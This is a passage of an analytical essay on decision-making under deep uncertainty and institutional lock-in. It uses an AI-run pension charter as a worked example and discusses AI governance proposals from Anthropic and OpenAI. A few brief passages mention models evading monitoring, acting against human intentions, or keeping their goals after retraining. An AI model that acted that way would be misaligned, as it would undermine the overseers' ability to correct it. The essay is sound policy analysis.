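An example shows how regret works and where the gains come from. Suppose the government is considering three ways to run the pension fund: the permanent charter enforced by AI, an AI-enforced charter that lapses unless parliament renews it every ten years, and administration by human officials under ordinary law. It tests each option in three futures. In the first, the charter's rules prove good. In the second, people later judge the rules to be wrong. In the third, a later majority tries to abuse the fund, for instance by cutting off its opponents' pensions. The table gives each option an invented score out of 100, with its regret in brackets.

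| Option | Rules prove good | Rules later judged wrong | Majority tries to abuse the fund | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent charter | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 90 (0) | 70 |
| Charter renewed every ten years | 90 (10) | 70 (0) | 40 (50) | 50 |
| Human administration | 60 (40) | 60 (10) | 30 (60) | 60 |

If the rules turn out to be wrong, for example, the renewable charter scores best, at 70. The permanent charter scores 0, so its regret is 70. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose the renewable charter, but that charter's largest regret, 50, is still high.

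In the table, the permanent charter fails only when its rules prove wrong and nobody can correct them, and the renewable one does badly only when a majority uses the renewal to harm people. The government could therefore let parliament renew most clauses every ten years but protect a few rights from any majority, such as the right to a pension regardless of religion or political opinion. Suppose this option scores 92, 60 and 75 in the three futures. It does slightly worse than the plain renewable charter if the rules prove wrong, because one of the protected clauses may be wrong too. Its regrets are 8, 10 and 15, so it is not the best option in any future, but its largest regret is only 15.

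The government can now ask how likely a mistake would have to be for the permanent charter to be the worse choice, as the researchers did for the port. The permanent charter does better on average than the new option only if the chance that people later judge the rules wrong is below a threshold of 12% to 20%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. A party that puts this chance at 30% and one that puts it at 80% should therefore both prefer the new option.

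This conclusion depends on the scores, including the new option's 75, which is based on the assumption that courts, or the AI systems themselves, can enforce protected rights against a determined majority. If that score were 45, the option's largest regret would also be 45, only slightly better than the plain renewable charter's 50. In a real study, analysts would vary this assumption along with the others, and might find that the quality of enforcement matters more than the length of the renewal period.

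A score out of 100 also does not reflect how long an outcome lasts. The permanent charter scores 0 whether its mistake harms people for thirty years or thirty thousand. To represent lock-in, analysts would have to add up the gains and losses over whole histories. The regret from an uncorrectable mistake would then grow with every year it lasted. But regret would also grow each year if an abusive majority used its first victory to abolish later renewals, so longer histories do not automatically favour the charter that is easier to change.

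Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to competing models of the climate and the economy, where it favours faster cuts in emissions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that max-min, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, often leads to overly cautious choices, and concludes that none of the available methods gives policymakers a unique and robust answer.

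In the pension example, most of the rules favor the charter with protected rights, which has the smallest maximum regret, the highest worst-case score and the highest unweighted average. But a government that chose the option that was best in the most futures would pick the permanent charter, which comes first in two of the three.

### Counting futures

RDM analysts often use a test called robust satisficing, under which an option is good if it does well enough in a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this is a reasonable way to choose.

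One of their worries is that an analyst who counts futures is using probabilities without admitting it. If the government calls any score of at least 60 acceptable, the permanent charter is acceptable in two futures out of three. But the government could split the other future in two, depending on whether people judge the rules wrong because the drafters made a mistake or because values changed. The charter would then be acceptable in only two futures out of four, although neither the charter nor the world has changed. A count is a reason to choose an option only if each future deserves the same weight, and giving them the same weight is much like calling them equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who introduced robustness as a criterion for planning in 1972, acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to treating the futures as equally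 likely.

This is awkward for RDM because, according to *How to think about an uncertain future*, its users tend to see estimating the chances of different outcomes under deep uncertainty as unnecessary. In a typical study, the share of futures in which an option fails would also be a poor estimate of its probability of failing. Robalino and Lempert, for example, chose their 1,611 futures for variety, so an option that failed in 5% of them would not have a 5% chance of failing.

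An analyst could instead count probability distributions, and call an option robust if it does acceptably well on average under most of them. One distribution might give the charter's rules a 10% chance of being wrong, and another a 50% chance. But if the analyst weights these two equally, and the weights represent how likely each is to be correct, they combine into a single 30% chance that the rules are wrong. RDM was supposed to work without a single probability of this kind.

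Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. When evidence is poor, the most reasonable opinion may be a vague one, which the whole set of distributions describes. None of the distributions is then the correct one, so a weight on a distribution is not the probability that it is correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

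The objection applies to choosing an option by counting the futures in which it succeeds, and much of RDM involves no such count. Neither the finding that a charter fails when lifespans rise and trained staff leave nor the threshold of 12% to 20% depends on how many of the simulated futures have those features. An RDM study that reports the conditions under which an option fails, and lets the parties judge how likely those conditions are, is therefore much less open to the objection than one that reports that an option succeeded in 83% of futures.

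### Settling for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is merely good enough. Suppose the government has not yet thought of the charter with protected rights, and accepts every option whose regret never exceeds 60. Human administration qualifies, since its largest regret is exactly 60. Yet the renewable charter scores higher in every future, by 90 to 60, 70 to 60 and 40 to 30. The rule therefore permits a choice that is certain to be worse than another available option.

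Defenders of RDM sometimes cite the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time should stop searching once they find something good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Simon was writing about options that turn up one after another, where looking further takes time and effort. A government that already knows all its options doesn't save any of that time or effort by choosing a worse one.

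The simplest solution is to treat being good enough as necessary but not sufficient. The government would first reject options that are unacceptable in too many futures, and then reject any that another option beats in every future. This rules out the option of human administration, and it fits RDM practice because analysts already compare the surviving options.

Mogensen and Thorstad also draw a positive argument for satisficing from voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If a second version of the subsidy joins the ballot and the 60% split evenly, the tax alone wins with 40%, although most voters like it less than either rival. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most supporters of one subsidy would also approve of the other, so adding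 the second version would not make the tax alone win. Satisficing resembles approval voting, while choosing the option that is best under the most distributions resembles voting for a single candidate. Protection against split votes is valuable because planners can divide any policy into dozens of slightly different versions.

However, satisficing gives this protection only if the standard for an acceptable option stays fixed. A standard based on regret can shift, because regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the government counts the futures in which each option scores within 20 points of the best. The permanent charter and the renewable charter each pass in two futures. Then someone proposes abolishing the fund and letting each generation start its own, which scores 95 if the charter's rules prove wrong and 10 otherwise. The best score in that future rises from 70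 to 95, so the renewable charter falls 25 points short and passes in only one future. The permanent charter still passes in two, so adding a proposal that hardly anyone would choose has made it the winner.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, such as a minimum pension. RDM's developers prefer regret because officials want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that avoiding such accidents matters more, and that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it. This seems right for lock-in too. If every available charter would leave a tenth of the population without pensions for a thousand years, a regret of zero would be no reason to sign one. But a fixed standard does not solve every problem. With a minimum score of 60, all three original options, including human administration,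 are acceptable in two futures. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that voting methods without any standard of acceptability might be better still.

### Framing the choice

Some of this criticism is less persuasive if RDM is mainly a way to prepare a decision. Helgeson argues that decision theorists usually take the table of actions, states and consequences as given, while planners under deep uncertainty put most of their effort into building it.

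Helgeson's example is a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers started with the option of leaving the system as it was, and set the goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the reservoirs would miss this goal. This reduced the many possible climates to two states, too dry and wet enough, so climate scientists only had to judge how likely the first was. But "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one, and the dividing line may be in the wrong place for any other plan, such as a larger reservoir.

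Lempert and colleagues, who developed RDM, wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs rather than determining the best strategy. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this is a large part of the method, but note that its developers also recommend robustness and satisficing as criteria for choosing, and that those recommendations need a defence.

The pension example supports Helgeson. Choosing by regret among the original three options left a largest regret of 50. Adding a better option reduced it to 15, and nearly any sensible rule would then have picked that option. A good redesign can make the choice of rule unimportant, but one may not be available when the parties disagree about values. Someone who thinks a majority should always be able to change any right would give the protected rights a low score in every future, and a table with a single set of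 scores cannot represent both that person's values and the drafters'.

### Whether RDM improves decisions

Some evidence suggests that RDM changes what people choose. *How media narratives can be used in Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2024) cites 2017 research by Min Gong and colleagues, in which people who saw a range of scenarios looked for more resilient strategies than people who saw a single best-estimate probability distribution. A more resilient strategy is not always better, since resilience costs money and the best estimate may be right.

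The same article describes a 2009 study of Israel's natural gas supply that ended with a strategy nobody had proposed at the start. This strategy did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. The fourth pension option illustrates the same kind of gain. The article also describes a study that tested 78 strategies for reopening California during the COVID-19 pandemic. Strategies that adjusted restrictions in response to hospital admissions and similar trends, with thresholds that changed over time, did better than every other type for both health and the economy. Both results come from models, so they show that analysts found promising plans but don't show that the plans worked.

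Sriver and colleagues compared RDM with a conventional analysis that combined all the evidence into one set of probabilities for the Port of Los Angeles. The two methods led to similar recommendations about the investment but gave decision makers different information. RDM may therefore add little to the final choice when scientists can estimate reasonable probabilities. The case for RDM is stronger when they cannot, but then there is also no trustworthy answer to compare its results with.

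Bonjean Stanton and Roelich reviewed 37 case studies in which planners used RDM or related methods for infrastructure such as water and transport. The methods worked well for producing plans that account for a range of deep uncertainties, but the studies largely left out the organisations and people making the decisions, including their habits, resources and fear of making mistakes. This gap could be serious for lock-in. An analysis might favour a renewable charter, but drafters who expect to lose the next election have a strong reason to make their rules permanent.

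Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues found 28 resources and 16 tools for this kind of planning, but report that few organisations use it in practice (*A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*). Early attempts to study its use include RAND's workshops with a Californian water agency. Groves, Knopman and colleagues documented the workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (2008) so that later teams could refine the approach.

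No study can yet show that RDM leads to better long-run results. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the method is only a few decades old, and people use it for policies whose effects will take much longer to appear. Its failures would also be hard to recognise, because a decision's outcome is an unreliable guide to how well it was made. A comparison over ten or twenty years is feasible for water supply, where planners soon learn whether the reservoirs ran dry, but it would be less informative about charters meant to last for centuries.

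### Proposals for AI governance

Several writers want to bring these methods to AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) was an early proposal. Drescher suggests building a shared, open model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios and that policy organisations could adapt to test their own plans. A consultancy could adapt it for organisations without the staff to do so. In June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance and saw a major risk that most organisations would lack the capacity to take part.

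*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses on the warning signs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to stricter safeguards when their models reach certain capability levels. But these triggers are internal to each company, and nobody has agreed on what governments, cloud providers and rival companies would do if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each of these parties would file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

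Mengesha supports this with experiments in which groups must invest together to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When players do not know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Lock-in poses the same problem, because nobody knows at what point an AI-run institution becomes impossible to change. A registry would show each party what the others intended to do, but not where that point lies. However, a group hoping to entrench itself could file a reassuring plan and willingly forfeit its bond in exchange for permanent power.

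*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a laboratory for simulating AI regulations before governments adopt them. Simulated companies and other actors would respond to the rules in their own interests, so that analysts could find regulations that strengthen or undermine each other. The laboratory could show, for instance, whether a costly safety rule drives small suppliers out of the market and leaves a pension fund dependent on a single supplier.

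### What a model of lock-in would need

To compare charters properly, analysts would need a model in which whether lock-in happens depends on what people do. It would have to represent each way an institution could change, such as amendment, a coup, invasion, gradual drift in the AI's goals, and loss of the staff who could replace the AI. Power would have to affect how likely these changes are, because a group that controls the fund can use it to make its own removal less likely. The model would have to include cases where the AI systems make the same mistake together, since independent errors are much easier to correct. People's opinions of the rules would also have to change over time, partly through the AI's influence.

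Finally, the model needs a measure of lock-in. Analysts could run it many times from the same starting point, with different chance events, and compare how many long-run outcomes remained likely before and after the charter took effect. They would need a separate measure of how good those outcomes were, because a count of likely outcomes alone would treat ruling out a tyranny as a loss.

Nobody seems to have built such a model, although several of its parts exist. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* simulates feedback between AI capability, harm to the public and regulation, but it is not about lock-in. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models a kind of lock-in in which health services adopt AI for isolated tasks and never make the larger changes that would bring most of the benefit. In that model, the order in which a government takes its measures matters as much as the measures themselves.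 The paper covers only one sector and has yet to fit its most important quantities to data. For values, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists lock-in after sudden social change as a topic future simulations could explore.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes closest for beliefs. It used three kinds of simulation, none of which included governments, laws or armies. Agents exchanged numbers in the first, opinions on questions of value in the second, and opinions in ordinary language in the third. For simplicity, the main text covers only the third. An RDM analyst would keep all three, because each makes a different assumption about how beliefs spread, and a plan that prevented lock-in under only one of them would not be robust.

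The model would be harder to check than one of carbon taxes. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce fifty years of history, but there is no history of AI-run institutions. Analysts could still test part of the model by running it without AI. About half of its constitutions should then end within nineteen years, and roughly 0.3% of its empires should fall each year. A model that failed this test would deserve little trust, but even one that passed could be wrong about everything AI adds, so analysts would have to vary their assumptions about AI very widely.

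They would also have to look for lock-in deliberately. If it occurred in one of every 10,000 futures, a random sample of 1,611 would have a 15% chance of including at least one case. An algorithm that searches for failures, like the one Robalino and Lempert used to check their result, would be much more likely to find it. The algorithm could also show how small a change in the charter would prevent lock-in, such as keeping 50 more trained officials or holding the first renewal after five years instead of ten.

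## When it pays to delay an irreversible choice

A government that has tested its pension charter against thousands of futures and still doesn't know whether the rules are good could put off signing it. Two papers showed why waiting can be better than deciding now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that its owners could develop at any time but never restore. If the owners may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, they have an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The gain from keeping a choice open until more information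 arrives is called option value.

Suppose the permanent charter is worth +100 if its rules are good and −100 if they are bad, and the government thinks there is a 60% chance that they are good. Signing now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

on average. Never signing is worth 0. Waiting a few years costs 10, because parliament may raid the reserves in the meantime, but it reveals whether the rules are good. The government would then sign only a good charter, so waiting is worth

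0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

A planner who looked only at the average would see a charter worth 20 and sign it, which is the mistake Henry described.

Delay is valuable here only because signing is irreversible and the government expects to learn something. If parliament could easily repeal a bad charter, the government might as well sign now and learn from the result. And if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. In the example, suppose waiting reveals the answer with probability *r*, and that otherwise the government signs anyway. Waiting is then worth 60*r* + 20(1 − *r*) − 10, which exceeds the value of signing now only if *r* is above 25%.

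Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, a case that Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Much of what people want to know about AI may instead depend on using it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing less powerful systems and learning from them, partly because most expert predictions had been wrong. For the pension fund, this suggests a trial in one region under a law that parliament can repeal. But a trial cannot show how the AI would behave once nobody could overrule it, which is the main thing the government needs to know about a permanent charter.

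The 1974 results also mainly cover all-or-nothing choices, whereas a government can decide how much of a charter to make permanent. Economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning more should always lead people to commit less when they can choose the degree of commitment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that the exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. They judge a choice by how close it comes to the option that leaves the most freedom later, which may not be the one that commits the least money. A government that trains 200 people to run the fund by hand cannot get the money back, but it has more options afterwards than if it had done nothing.

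Few studies have measured option value in practice. The OECD describes one on Costa Rican forests. It found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### When somebody else makes the later choice

The example assumes that whoever decides later will want what the government wants now. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the decision passes to people who will lock in the bad outcome, worth −100. Waiting is then worth

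(1 − *q*) × 60 + *q* × (−100) − 10 = 50 − 160*q*,

which beats 20 only if *q* is below about 19%. If the risk of such a takeover were 1% a year, and the cost of waiting stayed at 10, a delay of up to about 20 years would pay. At 3% a year the limit would be less than seven years.

This seems to favour signing early, but only if the charter would stop those people. If they could overturn it and impose the bad outcome, signing now would be worth 20 − 120*q*, and waiting would be better for any *q* below 75%. A government that wants to entrench its rules against its successors therefore needs evidence about enforcement as well as about the successors. It should also be suspicious of its own estimate of *q*, because nearly every ruler can find a reason to think the next one will be worse.

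Later people may also want something different without being wrong. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) treats uncertainty about future preferences as a reason to conserve, because future people may value a forest more than people do today. Whether a successor's different values are useful information or a threat depends on whose values should count. The calculation with *q* judges outcomes by the values of today's government.

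### When the parties disagree about what is good

The 60% in the example could be an official's confidence that the pension rules will work, or the share of voters who like what the rules would do. A better forecast of wages and lifespans may settle whether the rules will work, but it may do nothing to resolve a disagreement among voters about whether they like the effects.

Suppose that, whatever the forecast, the charter is worth +100 to a party that wants a guaranteed pension and −100 to a party that objects to binding later generations. The first party gets 90 instead of 100 if it waits and then signs, and the second gets −10 instead of 0 if it waits and then refuses. Waiting leaves each of them 10 worse off, however much they learn about pensions, because no forecast would change either party's choice.

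Each party must also consider that the other may hold power when the wait ends. Suppose the first party has a 50% chance of losing the decision, and the second would then permanently ban guaranteed pensions, an outcome the first also values at −100. Waiting is then worth −10 to the first party, and signing now is worth 100. Both parties therefore have a reason to lock in their own view as soon as they can. They could avoid this race by agreeing that neither will make its rules permanent, which is easier to agree on while neither knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) likewise lists agreements to share power after AGI among the measures that can work only if people begin them early.

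Delay could still help if the parties used the time to argue about what is fair as well as to collect data, since people sometimes change their minds about fairness. The government would then have to estimate the chance of such a change, and the 25% threshold would apply to that estimate too. If no one changes their mind, the parties need a rule for weighing rival values, which better forecasts do not provide.

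### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

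The pension fund would face the same problem even under a law that parliament could repeal. Suppose its AI has a fault that would do 100 points of harm if left uncorrected. Auditors have a 15% chance of finding the fault each year, while the cost of returning to human administration rises by 10 points a year as staff leave and other agencies adapt to the system. Correcting the fault is worthwhile for ten years, and the chance of finding it in that time is 80%. If the cost rises by 25 points a year, the government has only four years, and the chance falls to 48%.

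Better audits raise the first rate, and keeping trained staff lowers the second. Collingridge put more weight on the second kind of measure. He doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects well enough, and recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. This is good advice when such a technology is available, though the technology may cost more or do less. The advice is harder to follow when several countries are competing and the most powerful system is also the hardest to correct.

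### How delay can entrench something

Waiting preserves a choice only if the options stay the same in the meantime. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where governments that postpone action avoid spending they might later regret but allow damage that nobody can reverse. Acting and waiting both risk irreversible consequences, so a general preference for caution is not enough to decide between them.

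Postponing the pension charter has a similar effect if offices keep buying AI systems while parliament debates. After ten years without a decision, one supplier might have the kind of lead Arthur described, and its software might already determine how every office treats a claim. Replacing that system could be harder than repealing a law, even though no law had made it permanent.

AI may also reduce what people can learn in a given number of years. MacAskill expects AI to produce a century's worth of technological change in less than a decade. He imagines the years after 1925 going ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If technology speeds up this much but parliaments keep their usual timetable, a five-year delay might give them five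 years to debate fifty years' worth of change.

### Temporary commitments and amendment rules

In essays for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should have sunset clauses, so that they expire unless renewed. He thinks this is particularly suitable for questions that people are not yet wise enough to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space. The laws and institutions could expire after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing. The computing limit would bring the review forward if change accelerated.

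His main example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The example is encouraging, but Intelsat's members could safely work under provisional rules for nine years because no member was likely to use a satellite network to take control of the others.

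MacAskill acknowledges the objection that rivals might spend huge resources on gaining influence in time for the renewal. Another objection is that renewal may become automatic. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. If a pension fund's charter is up for renewal every ten years, with a 90% chance of passing each time, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. If no staff remain who could run the fund any other way, the chance of passing each time might rise to 99%, which would give the charter a 90% chance of surviving ten renewals.

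The default outcome when nobody acts also matters. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a pension fund stopped paying in the same way, it would be a disaster, so the government would need a fallback, such as ordinary law, and enough people to administer it.

Amendment rules leave an institution in place until enough people agree to change it. Norway's parliament can pass a constitutional amendment only by a two-thirds majority, and only after an election has been held since the amendment was proposed. This gives voters a chance to remove a party that wants to entrench itself, unless the party controls the election. The German constitution forbids outright any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Courts have to interpret such a rule, as would an AI system that enforced it.

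High voting thresholds also let a minority keep a bad rule. If changing the pension charter requires a two-thirds vote, 34% of parliament can preserve a clause that everyone else considers unjust. Letting a bare majority change the threshold would defeat its purpose, because that majority could lower the threshold and then repeal the right it protects.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection, which Ord describes in *The precipice*. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is best. It would make no irreversible choices about that future until then. MacAskill regards the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for a society that can find its way to a very good future without deciding in advance what that future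 is.

Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe shrinks what humanity could ever reach by about one part in five billion each year, so a thousand-year wait would shrink it by only one part in five million. The risk that somebody ends the reflection early is far more serious. In the pension example, waiting stopped being worthwhile when the chance of a bad successor reached about 19%. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a group breaks the truce and imposes its own values, the cumulative chance passes 19% after about two centuries.

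Preventing this would take an authority able to stop anyone on Earth, and later in space, from acting alone. Hanson objects that such an authority could itself become permanent and would hold back the competition that now produces change. His objection is serious because somebody would have to decide which actions are irreversible, whose arguments count and when the reflection is over. A looser version, in which many states keep the peace and go on arguing, would need less central power but would be easier to break. Defenders of delay can reply that people will make these choices anyway, and that a hurried contest between a few powers is unlikely to lead to better ones.

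### Who can change Anthropic's rules

AI companies already have to decide how much to fix in advance. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company tries to train into its general-access models. It explains the reasons for most of them and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the models should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Anthropic wants this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

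The case for a model that accepts correction resembles the argument for option value, because such a model leaves its developers free to act on what they learn later. Anthropic can rewrite its constitution at any time, at almost no cost. Changing the models is more expensive because it requires further training, and the experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a new constitution would not guarantee that the models' goals change. Users and governments cannot rewrite the constitution, but users can switch to another supplier and governments can pass a law.

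The freedom to revise a promise also weakens it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy has dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. A company may have good reasons to drop such a commitment, for example if it now thinks less careful rivals would take the lead. But outsiders who relied on the promise had no say in the change.

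Who can exercise this freedom depends partly on the control rules in the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes these rules. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

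The founders' control ends once the number of them still at that company has been below three for 90 days. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, this would take a little over 20 years on average. The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended, so it is much less locked in than the permanent pension charter. How much less depends on whose consent an amendment needs. If it needs only people who already control the company, the rule protects their ability to change course and does very little for the public. Investors who dislike the arrangement can sell their shares at little cost, but this leaves the same people in charge.

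### Limits on AI capability

OpenAI has proposed delay on a larger scale. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman propose evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and ask developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

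Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too strong, because a limit that can rise still constrains developers if the conditions for raising it are hard to meet. A permanent limit would also have to rest on what people know now, which is less than they will know later. But Downes has a point about the current proposal, because Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement and envisaged an international authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful projects.

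A company can quickly abandon a voluntary limit, and it can delete a model it regrets training if nobody has copied it. But it cannot easily undo what the model has contributed to other systems, and competitors would still know that such a model is possible. The main drawback of waiting is that a less careful developer may build such a model first, which is the risk *q* in the pension example. A pause by one company may increase that risk, while a pause by all the leading developers would reduce it.

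Developers need a common measure to set a joint limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Developers calculate perplexity from a model's loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

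| Model | Loss after the first stage | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could make the number look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on the first stage alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and could thus entrench a way of building AI that he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

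Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. He suggests bringing in outside auditors and waiting before using a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted such a wait, of 14 days, but exempts safety work. If a delay this short cost 1 in the pension example instead of 10, it would be worthwhile even with a 3% chance of revealing the answer. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as making models more capable, and that nobody outside can check whether it follows the rule. Auditors could check if Anthropic gave them access to its internal records. To stop the company from ending the wait early, they would also need a power that it could not simply take back.

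## Planning studies that include several value systems

AI developers could agree on how to measure a model's capability and still disagree about which decisions people should leave to it. They argued about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that asking people to give up all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will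 to AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that this resembles Altman's stated position and that Axios stands by its original report. None of the executives who spoke publicly argued for government by AI, so the dispute is weaker evidence of a clash of values among them than the headlines suggest. Others clearly start from different values. Maryland governor Wes Moore argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

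### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Much of the argument over automation is about facts. Supporters say that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Critics reply that giving up some decisions would gradually lead people to give up all of them, which is also a factual claim.

Other parts of the argument are about values, and a better forecast would not settle them, just as it would not settle the dispute over the permanent pension charter. Amodei doubts that autocracies make better decisions than democracies. He says that even if they did, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security, and he applies the same argument to government by AI, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. Moore's objection also does not depend on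 how well AI would govern. In contrast, someone who opposes self-driving cars only because of accidents should change their mind if the accidents stop.

In practice, disputes about values and disputes about facts are hard to separate, because people's values affect which facts they accept. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, illustrates this with survey research by the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Americans who knew more science were more likely to know which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, whatever their politics. But liberals and conservatives who knew more science disagreed more about whether human activity is warming the climate than those who knew less.

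*Information and worldviews influence in unclear goals decision-making* describes an experiment with 255 decision-makers that varied both the information they received and how clear their goals were. The results supported the hypothesis that people without a clear goal rely on their worldview instead, which then affects how they use information. A better forecast of a pension fund's finances might therefore change fewer votes in a divided parliament than forecasters expect.

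### The lake model

Researchers often try out methods for such problems on the lake model, which the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues developed in 1999. A town beside a lake earns money from activities that release phosphorus into the water. Phosphorus feeds algae, and past a threshold the lake turns murky and may stay that way. If *X* is the amount of phosphorus in the lake, then

*X*(*t* + 1) = *X*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *X*(*t*)^*q* / (1 + *X*(*t*)^*q*) − *b* *X*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

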